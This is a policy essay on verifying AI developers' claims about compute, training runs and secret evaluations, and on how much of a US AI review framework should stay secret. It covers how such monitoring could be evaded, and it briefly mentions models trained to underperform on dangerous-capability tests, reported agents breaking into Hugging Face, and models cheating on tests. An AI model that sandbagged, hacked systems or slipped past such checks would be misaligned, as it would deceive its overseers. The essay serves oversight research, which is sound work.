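A developer can commit to a file without showing it to anyone. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing a single digit in the file would produce a completely different string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. If the developer later shows an auditor its job log for August, the auditor hashes the log and compares the result with the string published in August.

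Before hashing a short record, the developer adds a long random number to it. Otherwise, if the secret were a test score in whole percentage points, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

The developer can hash the entries of a long log in pairs, then hash those hashes in pairs, and so on until one string remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of ten million, the developer reveals that entry and about 24 hashes, and keeps the other entries secret.

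A commitment shows that nobody has changed the record since a certain date. A digital signature also shows who vouched for it. Neither shows that the record was true or complete, so the auditor still has to trust whoever wrote it or check it another way.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes committing to all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, which is harder to invent. Devices on the cables would hash the traffic and send the auditor only the hashes. The operator would store the traffic itself and produce any piece the auditor asked for, which a secure facility would check. Optical splitters would let the operator confirm that only hashes reached the auditor. The design has not been built, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months.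 The design would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over those cables, but it wouldn't directly show whether anyone had trained one.

### Enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read or alter. An auditor can check from a distance what software is running in it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes the steps:

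1. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The processor hashes the software and settings loaded into the enclave.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature, and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

If everything matches, the auditor has evidence that the approved program started in a genuine enclave, while the model and data inside stay hidden. But the auditor has to trust the chipmaker and assume that nobody has broken the chip's defences.

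That second assumption is doubtful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security features of this kind. Engineers often can't fix a hardware flaw after the chip has left the factory. An auditor checking an ordinary company might reasonably accept this risk, but a government checking a rival government probably wouldn't.

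*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests a stronger version, in which each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof box with a second, openly designed processor that monitors what goes in and out. Opening the box would erase its secret keys. The second processor could then certify, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact figure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper resistance and owner privacy among the problems researchers still have to solve.

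### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. For example, the developer can commit to a model by sharing its hash, then prove that the model with that hash produced a particular answer. The auditor has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not the developer's chips.

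Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes a great deal of computation, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. For a model with 13 billion parameters, which is still much smaller than frontier models, *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

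The lightweight alternative in *Towards Verifiable AI* is much faster. The developer commits to all the intermediate values in the calculation and reveals a small sample of them. The commitment took about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12. But the auditor gets a spot check instead of a full proof, and the revealed sample includes some of the model's weights.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) can certify the outcome of training for a much larger model than earlier systems could. In a benchmark on synthetic inputs, it produced a certificate in 41 to 59 seconds, and an auditor could check it in under half a second. It is fast because the proof covers one evaluation of the model instead of every training step, so the certificate is poor evidence of how much compute the training used.

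### Re-running a sample of the work

Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training. An auditor can load one checkpoint, repeat the declared training steps on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

The developer mustn't know in advance which segments the auditor will choose. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer first commits to the checkpoints. The auditor then chooses segments using a random number that didn't exist when the developer committed, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger.

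If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreported one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the log, which makes sampling practical for very large data centres.

Rerunning a computation rarely gives exactly the recorded result, even when the record is true, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The auditor has to allow some difference, but not so much that a false record passes.

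A match also doesn't prove that the developer did the work as claimed. Someone who hasn't done the training might still be able to construct a series of checkpoints that passes a spot check. Baker and colleagues list further defences that would make this harder, such as requiring the developer to use verifiably random starting values and to put the training data in a random order. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments.

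The re-run needs the developer's code, data and model, so it has to happen somewhere both the developer and the auditor trust. Under one arrangement, the auditor would supply and guard the chips, and the developer would control everything that left the building. The public would learn only whether the records matched.

### Sensors outside the chip

A sensor on a power cable doesn't depend on software that the operator controls. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, such as answering prompts, and tested it on recordings in which short bursts of model training interrupted that work. The detector caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of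 permitted work.

This is a good result for a single chip running a small model. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the same rate held across 100,000 chips, the auditor would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Kimpson found that if an operator ran some training while the auditor was recording permitted work, the detector could later miss hidden training without any sign that something was wrong. The auditor therefore needs to supervise the recording as well as guard the sensor.

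A single meter for a whole building would be much easier to install. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter taking two or more readings a second. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Against the best disguise they found, it caught at least 87% of runs over a day. They had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that total power use can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

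| Method | What it can show | What stays hidden | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment or signed log | Nobody has changed the record since a given date | The record | Whoever wrote the record |
| Enclave | An approved program started in genuine hardware | The model and data | The chipmaker, and the chip's resistance to attack |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation gives a stated result | The secret inputs | The proof software |
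| Re-running a sample | The declared work gives the declared results | Everything except the verdict | The security of the place where the re-run happens |
| Outside sensor | The chips behave as the declared work would make them behave | Code, model and data | The sensor and the recordings used to set it up |

### How close the methods are to use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated how long each method would take to be ready: under a year for a detailed private register of training runs, one to three years for chip-activity sensors, one to four for enclaves, one to five for re-running, and two to five for sealed boxes of the kind Petrie and colleagues propose. Scher and Thiergart made these estimates in November 2024 with hostile governments in mind, so some of the methods might be good enough for checking a company sooner.

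In July 2025, Baker and colleagues concluded that people could probably evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research made substantial progress. Sensors were only proposals then, but Kimpson has since tested one on a real chip. Enclaves are closer to ordinary use. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that the enclaves available for graphics processors didn't yet support work spread over several chips. A year later, Bicakci described a Microsoft cloud service that runs a language model in an enclave, under a published policy that lists the approved versions of the model and its software.

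### Compute accounting

None of these methods alone shows that a developer has declared everything. Compute accounting is meant to fill that gap, by comparing the work a data centre declares with the total work its chips did. The total is:

operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) applies the same formula to a cloud company's allocation logs and billing records to work out how much compute each customer has used. A customer could split a job between several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share their figures.

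An auditor can count chips and hours fairly easily, and can look up or measure the peak speed. Utilisation is much harder, because it can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have optimised it. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways around this problem:

- **Assume efficiency.** The auditor calculates how many chip-hours the declared work would have taken if the developer had run it efficiently, and compares that with the hours the chips were active.
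- **Measure operations.** The auditor estimates the total number of operations from power use and other readings, and compares it with the declared number.
- **Match signatures.** The auditor checks that the power pattern in each chip-hour fits a declared job.

Scher and Thiergart explain that, whichever method the auditor uses, the developer then has to show that there aren't enough unverified chip-hours left to break the rule.

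Recomputation complicates the comparison. Training a model produces intermediate results that the chips need again a moment later. Storing them takes up scarce memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips calculate them again. The count of hardware operations includes these repeats, but the count of model operations does not. In a standard training run that recomputes everything it can, the chips perform about eight hardware operations for every six model operations.

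Suppose sensors indicate 8 × 10²⁵ hardware operations, and the developer declares 6 × 10²⁵ model operations and says the rest was recomputation. The remaining 2 × 10²⁵ may well have been recomputation, but they could also have been another job. An auditor could limit this gap by capping the ratio of hardware to model operations. Banning recomputation would close it completely, but Baker and colleagues warn that this would make training considerably less efficient. The problem mostly disappears when a model is only answering prompts, because the chips then normally have nothing to recompute.

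The auditor and developer also have to agree on what belongs in the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a project used, including recomputation, discarded experiments and any larger model the developer trained to teach the final one. It criticises guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that would leave out recomputation and discarded branches. One of its examples is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million without counting the model that helped train it.

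Casper and colleagues would let developers' compute totals exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a compute limit didn't discourage safety work. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could check. This seems sensible for a legal threshold, but an auditor checking a claim about what the chips were doing should count the exempt work too, because a developer could hide a job by labelling it as safety work.

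### An invented example: six weeks without a large training run

Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips says that it trained no large model for six weeks, a claim like the one in Anthropic's announced delay. A large model here is one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Six weeks is 1,008 hours, so the developer had 100.8 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer says they averaged 40% of full speed, which makes 1.45 × 10²⁶. Its log of customer service, small experiments and safety research adds up to the same number. If an auditor has confirmed all of that work, and recomputation is negligible, subtracting the verified work from the claimed total leaves nothing for a hidden run.

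But the 40% came from the developer. If its engineers actually achieved more, the chips did more work than the log contains:

| Actual utilisation | Total operations | Verified work | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.45 × 10²⁶ | 1.45 × 10²⁶ | 0 |
| 41% | 1.49 × 10²⁶ | 1.45 × 10²⁶ | 0.04 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 1.81 × 10²⁶ | 1.45 × 10²⁶ | 0.36 × 10²⁶ |

At 50%, the unexplained work is 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the limit and nearly as much as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The declared work would have needed only 80,000 of the chips, leaving 20,000 free for the whole six weeks.

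Random sampling can help an auditor detect false entries in a compute log. Suppose the developer has committed to a log that assigns every chip-hour to a job. The auditor picks entries at random and re-runs them on the same kind of chip. If the developer had invented a fifth of the entries to hide a run, 20 checks would have about a 99% chance of including at least one invented entry. If it had instead padded every entry, recording 48 minutes of work as an hour, the first re-run would finish 12 minutes early.

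Now suppose all 300 entries check out, and the auditor can rule out any timing difference of more than about 90 seconds an hour. The auditor can then be 95% confident that less than 1% of the entries are invented. Invented entries could therefore hide about 0.2 × 10²⁵ operations at 50% utilisation, and the timing error could hide another 0.4 × 10²⁵. The sum, about 0.6 × 10²⁵, is well below the limit of 10²⁵, so the log now supports the developer's claim. If each entry came from a job using 1,000 chips, the 300 re-runs would take 300,000 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the total chip-hours. A secure cluster of 1,000 chips could finish them in under two weeks.

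A developer could defeat the timing test by handing over needlessly slow code, which would make the re-run take the full hour. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the code for unused calculations, but expect this to be difficult. The calculation also covers only the 100,000 chips that the auditor knows about. The auditor would have to find out about a second data centre in some other way, such as from chip sales records or a whistleblower.

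An electricity meter alone can't rule out a large amount of hidden work, because the energy per operation varies so much that the same reading fits very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a power reading can't exclude, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed. If the auditor has only the meter reading and the declared number format, the worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format. Re-running the declared work would lower the upper figure to 0.34, but only if the auditor also knew the chips' clock speed, which nobody can yet check reliably from outside.

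Under every restriction they considered, the figure fell to 0.059. For the invented developer, that would still be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twice the limit. The comparison is rough, because they measured individual A100 chips and don't offer a formula for a whole data centre. But it suggests a power meter is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for proving that a developer stayed under the limit.

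### Proving a score on a secret test

An evaluation can involve two secrets that belong to different people. In the earlier invented example, a model solved 20 of 50 hacking tasks. Suppose a government agency has classified the tasks, and the developer won't let anyone copy the model. An enclave could run the test without either side seeing the other's secret:

1. The agency commits to the tasks, the scoring program and the settings. The developer commits to the model.
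2. Both inspect the program that will run the test, and confirm that it will release only the score.
3. They send the encrypted tasks and model to the enclave, which proves to both that it is running that program.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a record containing the hashes of the model and the test, the score and the time.

Anyone with the signed record can confirm that a model with this hash scored 40% on a test with that hash. To connect the score to the product, the developer also has to prove that the model it sells has the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a system of this kind, with a public registry of results that a model's users could check. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, but they expect the security features behind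 that pilot to be hackable.

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave and remove the need to trust a chipmaker. But hacking tests can use millions of tokens per attempt, so the proof would take far too long at the speeds reported for zkLLM. Enclaves are more practical for now, although the agency would also have to build the model's simulated target network inside the enclave.

The signed record can't show that the test was good. Fifty easy tasks and fifty hard ones would produce equally valid signatures. Bicakci says the same about grant applications, where attestation can show which model and scoring rules an agency used but not that the decision was right. Someone with access to the tasks still has to judge whether they measure a dangerous ability, and for a classified test that means an independent expert with a security clearance.

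A genuine score can also mislead. A developer could run the test ten times and publish only the lowest score, unless the enclave numbers every attempt and the registry lists them all. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. Checking the training for it would be hard without exposing the developer's secrets.

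Commitments could still make a classified benchmark fairer. The NSA could commit to its tasks and threshold before testing any model, and later prove to each developer that it had used them unchanged for every model. A developer whose model the agency placed above the threshold would then know that its rivals had faced the same test, but not whether the test measured anything useful.

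## When does secrecy protect security, and what does it cost?

Technical methods can prove narrow claims about secret records, but someone still has to decide which records should be secret. The debate over government AI testing is mostly about which information an enemy could use and for how long, and hardly anyone in it wants everything published.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test questions. A developer that has seen them can train its model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score then measures memory as well as ability. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a benchmark's published questions but only 50% of similar questions that nobody outside the agency has seen. The gap shows that the published score is inflated, which the agency couldn't have detected this way if it had published every question. A developer that wanted to avoid a review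 could also train its model to fail the questions it had seen.

Detailed results can also help attackers. The transcript of a successful break-in is close to a set of instructions, and a criminal can use a list of the tasks a model solved to decide which jobs to give it. Defenders can use the same information, but they need time. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Anthropic delayed the release of Claude Mythos after the model proved able to find thousands of unknown flaws in common software, and gave about 150 organisations a preview so that they could start on repairs. Publishing the flaws before those organisations had time to fix them would have been reckless.

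A government's choice of tests can also reveal its intelligence interests. If the NSA tested whether models could break into one make of industrial controller, a foreign government that used the controller would benefit from knowing about the test, even without seeing the results.

Finally, developers can refuse a voluntary review, and they are more likely to share a model without its safeguards if they trust the reviewers to keep what they learn confidential. Britain's AI Security Institute seems to get unusual access partly for this reason. This is a strong reason to protect what companies submit but a weak reason to hide the government's own rules.

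### What secrecy costs

Mistakes last longer when few people can see them. The Pentagon's mistake about installed Claude models might have lasted longer if fewer people had been able to see it. Outsiders learned about a gap in the review framework only from a leak. Axios reported in September that the final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. If officials had published a draft, someone would probably have pointed out the gap within days.

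Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out favouritism, so even honest officials can't show a rejected company that they treated it like everyone else.

Companies find it hard to plan. Axios reported that officials at the August meeting didn't let companies scan or photograph the framework, so even the invited firms were working largely from memory. One person told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". Companies were also unsure how to start a review and who would see their models.

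Firms that weren't invited knew even less. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that these firms might not volunteer for a process they didn't understand. That would harm security as well as fairness, because the government can't test models that firms don't submit.

Secrecy can also hold back research, though this harm is harder to measure. After CAISI published a finding about how models cheat in tests, a university team could repeat the work, correct it or build a better test. Other researchers may spend months rediscovering a finding that the government keeps secret, or may never discover it.

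### The argument over the White House framework

The White House hasn't made a detailed public case for withholding the framework. Apart from the August remark about unclassified material, the main defences have been national security and the claim, reported by the Daily Signal, that the document is still evolving. The government cited national security again when it refused to release the records in October. Semafor asked for the reasons in August and got no reply. It also reported that officials had told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

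A Semafor commentator offered a better defence of the secrecy than officials did, arguing that the government wasn't hiding a method of certifying models as safe, because nobody has one yet. The commentator compared AI to aircraft in the 1920s, before decades of regulation and research made flying safe. On this view, the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack and defence, and any government would want to keep that private.

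This is a good reason to hide what officials learn from a model, but a much weaker reason to hide the rules for getting access to the model. If the method is still immature, publishing it would reveal little to an enemy and might attract useful criticism. The column itself conceded that a wholly secret process doesn't inspire confidence, and pointed out that governments don't approve medicines or test cars that way.

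On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked President Trump to release the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accepted that officials might need to withhold some passages for confidentiality or national security, but said the government had a duty to disclose the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed the text while it was writing its own.

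The weak point of the letter is the phrase "operational details". It could mean something harmless to disclose, such as the deadline for a decision, or something sensitive, such as the building where the government stores a company's model.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". This is mostly right, but the programme includes security arrangements, and publishing them could help a thief. It is also unclear whether the threshold for review should be secret, because it is part of both the benchmark and the programme.

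### What would an adversary gain, and what would an auditor lose?

The answer differs a lot between the parts of a review. In the table, the auditor is someone outside government without a security clearance.

| Item | What an adversary would gain from publication | What an auditor would lose from secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Material to train on, and hints about US hacking methods | The chance to judge whether the test measures a real danger |
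| Scores | A little from totals, a lot from transcripts | Evidence that similar models got similar treatment |
| Threshold | A target to stay just below | A check that officials used one standard |
| Procedures | Very little, apart from security arrangements | Deadlines and duties to compare with what officials did |
| Participants | Names of organisations to attack for early access | A way to look for favouritism |
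| Legal authority | Nothing obvious | The limits on what officials may do |

The case for publication is clearest for legal authority. Officials have an interest in frank legal advice, but they can name the statute they rely on without releasing the lawyer's memo. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Some officials seem to see the value of this. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that the Pentagon's Emil Michael said on 4 November that a government task force would soon list all the laws and regulations that apply to AI developers, partly to give Americans confidence in the companies.

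The case for secrecy is clearest for test tasks, at least while they are in use. An agency could publish them after retiring them, so that other researchers could judge how good the past tests were. It would have to leave out tasks that revealed a method the government still uses.

Deciding whether to keep the threshold secret is more difficult. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long published technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Companies could work out their obligations in advance, but they could also design products to fit just under the limit. After the United States restricted chips with fast connections in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 for China, a version of its A100 chip with the connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The government tightened the rules a year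 later.

De Mooy suggests pairing a public screen with a classified benchmark. For example, the government could ask for any model that used more than a stated amount of training compute or passed a stated score on a public hacking test, then use the classified benchmark to decide which of those models were covered. With a public screen, most developers would at least know when to ask whether their model was covered. The screen would need regular updates, because developers can greatly improve a model after its main training run with little extra compute.

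Publishing scores alongside outcomes makes it harder to keep the threshold secret. If officials announced that a model with a score of 40 was below the threshold and another with 55 was above it, everyone would know that the threshold lay between those scores. After ten such announcements, the range might be very narrow. An agency that wants to keep its threshold secret therefore has to publish only the scores or only the outcomes, or group the scores into broad bands.

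Without either, developers have little protection against error. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, complained in June that a company can decline the review but "can't decline the label" of covered frontier model, Breaking Defense reported. The company should at least receive its own score and the reasons for the decision, even if the public doesn't.

Nearly all review procedures could be public. De Mooy would set a maximum length for each review and let the company release the model when time ran out, unless officials invoked a legal power to stop it. Every review would end in one of five ways: approval, approval with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to give written reasons. Enemies would gain almost nothing from knowing these procedures, and an auditor could use them to spot reviews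 that broke the rules.

The names of trusted partners are sensitive for a shorter time than officials seem to assume. They help a thief get access to a model only until it goes on general sale, and GPT-5.6 was released to the public about two weeks after the first approved companies got it. Companies might still object on commercial grounds to being named, and a partner that keeps access to a version with weaker safeguards would remain a target.

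Secrecy also hides the framework from the public better than from spies. Officials showed it to staff from many companies, and a foreign intelligence service might well learn the main points from one of them. A small AI company or a university researcher has no way to do this.

### The precedent of the intelligence budget

Officials have predicted serious harm from disclosure before, and one of those predictions has been tested over many years. The US government kept its total intelligence spending secret for most of the period after the Second World War. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* set out the two main arguments for this secrecy in 2007. The first was that a sudden rise or fall in the total could alert enemies to a new programme or a cutback. The second was that it would be practically impossible to disclose only the total, because officials would have to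 explain what it included, and their explanations would reveal more.

The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, sued for the intelligence budget figures. In response, the government released the total for 1997 ($26.6 billion). It released the 1998 total voluntarily, then refused to release more. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, swore in a 1999 case that the figures would give foreign spies a "valuable benchmark", according to the federation's *A New Milestone in Intelligence Budget Disclosure*. In 2003 he told a court that disclosing the total would cause "serious damage". A year later John McLaughlin, then acting director, said that even budget figures from 50 years earlier had to stay secret. Judges accepted these statements and ruled for the government, according to the federation's *DNI Discloses National Intelligence Program Budget*.

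In 2007 Congress ordered the director of national intelligence to publish the national intelligence programme's total budget every year. The Pentagon has also published its separate military intelligence total back to that year, though no statute requires it to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The national total fell from $76.5 billion in 2024 to $73.3 billion in 2025, then rose to $78.1 billion in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. Officials once said that revealing such changes would help enemies.

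Publishing these budget figures didn't lead to wider disclosure either. When the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its request for 2027, it said it would disclose no other budget figures except unclassified ones (ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026)). In October the Pentagon said that publishing its 2026 total of $30.9 billion did not jeopardise any classified activity, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026).

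Outsiders can't prove that the disclosures did no harm, since evidence of harm would probably be secret. But officials who expected serious harm would be unlikely to publish a figure that the law doesn't require. The precedent suggests that judges should be more sceptical of general predictions that publishing totals will cause harm, and that the government could safely publish how many AI models it reviews each year. However, a spending total is of little use to an auditor, because it doesn't show what share goes on AI chips.

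### Public rules for secret software flaws

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is a closer precedent for the AI framework. US officials use it to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw they have found, so that the maker can repair it, or to keep quiet and use the flaw for spying, police work or military operations. The NSA runs the process's secretariat.

The written rules date from 2010 and were secret at first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them in 2014 and obtained a redacted version. In November 2017 the White House published a charter with a classified annex. The charter names the agencies that take part and lists what they must weigh, such as how widely the product is used, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. After an agency submits a flaw, the others have five working days to say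 whether they have an interest in it. At least once a year, the board must reconsider every flaw it keeps secret.

The government therefore publishes how the programme works but keeps the flaws secret, much as Chilson would do with AI reviews. The flaws are at least as sensitive as a review of commercial models, because some are in use against foreign governments.

Public rules haven't made the process easy to audit. A 2019 law requires an annual count of the flaws the government discloses. The first public count, for 2023, was 39, including ten flaws that officials had considered in earlier years. The government didn't say how many it kept, so outsiders can't work out the proportion. The NSA has said it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it finds, but the remaining few could be the most dangerous. Under the charter, agreements with companies or foreign partners may also limit what officials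 can disclose. A similar exception in the AI framework could become large, since the executive order calls for nondisclosure terms with developers.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 showed the risk of keeping a software flaw secret. The NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without reporting it. After someone stole the agency's hacking tools, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March. In May, WannaCry used the same flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Many owners hadn't installed the fix. Earlier disclosure would have given them years instead of two months to do so, though the NSA would have lost whatever intelligence the flaw provided.

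### How often do officials classify too much?

Official reviews suggest overclassification is common. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office examined 111 classified documents from five Pentagon offices and questioned the classification of 29 of them, or 26%. The sample wasn't random, so the figure may not hold for the Pentagon as a whole.

The interagency panel that hears declassification appeals released more text in about seven in ten of the documents it decided between 1996 and the mid-2010s. The rate would probably be lower for classified documents in general, because people tend to appeal when they have a good case, and some of the secrets had become less sensitive with age. In January 2022 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told two senators that flaws in the classification system were harming national security by slowing information sharing.

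None of this evidence concerns AI tests, but it does mean that a classification stamp is fairly weak proof that publication would do harm. Officials have good reason to be too cautious, because a leak could end their careers and they rarely suffer for classifying a harmless page.

### The AI 2040 plan

AI 2040 is a set of proposals for a future in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development and check each other's compliance. Its transparency plan goes much further than any proposal for the White House framework. It covers research on new AI systems as well as tests of finished ones, and compares four options.

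| Option | What the public would see | What would stay inside | Estimated share of research methods that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and training runs | Model weights, some data and some settings | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports by auditors | Most research | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | All research, with staff and auditors confined to the site | About 14% |
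| Shutdown | Declarations of compute and the results of inspections | No large-scale research to protect | Not applicable |

The first three options would keep the model weights secret and let the public go on using the models. They would also let both governments see how the data centres used their chips.

The plan recommends total research transparency. Outsiders could request almost anything from a data centre's records, but the outgoing connection would carry only about a megabyte a second, and everyone could see what passed through it. This design protects models much better than ideas, because a two-terabyte file of model weights would take about 23 days to send using the whole connection, while a short piece of code describing a new training method would take less than a second.

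Under filtered transparency, the main source of leaks would be researchers, who would go home at night remembering what they had learned. This helps explain why redacting the reports reduces the estimated leak only from 67% to 47%. Algorithmic security reduces it to 14% by preventing staff and auditors from leaving. The public would then have to trust a few auditors who couldn't describe what they had seen.

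Leaked methods would help anyone running a secret AI project in breach of the agreement. The plan accepts this risk because it treats bad regulation as the greater danger. If research is secret, regulators have to rely on experts who work for the companies they regulate. Open research lets rival companies and independent scientists attack a weak safety argument, and would give companies less reason to race for a secret advantage. However, a company might avoid looking for bad behaviour in its models if it had to publish everything it found.

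The leak estimates are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts, so only their ranking of the options deserves much weight. The recommendation also depends on the agreement, because a company that published its training methods today would be giving them to competitors who had promised nothing in return. The argument about expert criticism still applies now, and more easily to evaluations, since a company can publish a test result without revealing how it built the model.

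### Delays, summaries and cleared reviewers

**Delayed release** suits information that is sensitive only for a time. Executive Order 13526 requires officials to choose a date or event for declassification when they classify something, and sets a default of ten years if they can't. Ten years is too long for a report on an AI model to be useful, so release could instead be tied to an event, such as the repair of a flaw, the general release of the model or the retirement of a test.

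The publication date shouldn't depend entirely on the developer. If a report stayed secret until the developer fixed a flaw, the developer could suppress the report by never fixing it. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days before they publish. An AI agency could do the same and grant extensions only for a written reason. The drawback is that the developer might release another model during those 90 days.

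**A public summary with a classified annex** can be adopted immediately, but readers depend on whoever writes the summary. Suppose the annex records that a model solved 20 of 50 hacking tasks with five attempts at each. If officials write only that the model "poses no unacceptable risk", nobody can check the claim. They could instead publish the model version, the test date, the number of tasks and attempts, and the success rate to the nearest ten percentage points. An attacker would learn hardly anything more, and officials would be committed to facts that an inspector general could later compare with the annex.

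**Cleared independent reviewers** could make that comparison before publication. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body whose members can read classified files, reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in a similar way. Officials had credited NSA surveillance with helping to stop dozens of terrorist plots. The board reported publicly in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records programme made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome. Congress ended the programme the next year.

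The board's report shows that reviewers can test a secret claim and publish a damaging conclusion without exposing the sources behind it. But the board began its review after Edward Snowden had leaked the programme's existence, so the report is weaker evidence that reviewers will find problems that aren't already public. Reviewers' independence also depends on their job security. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the board's members, leaving too few for it to start new work.

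Few people have both a clearance and recent experience of frontier models, and many of those who do work for the developers. A review panel would have to bar its members from judging recent employers, and pay enough to attract people who could earn far more at those companies. Members would also need fixed terms and the right to publish an unclassified dissent, or officials could pick the reviewers who agreed with them.
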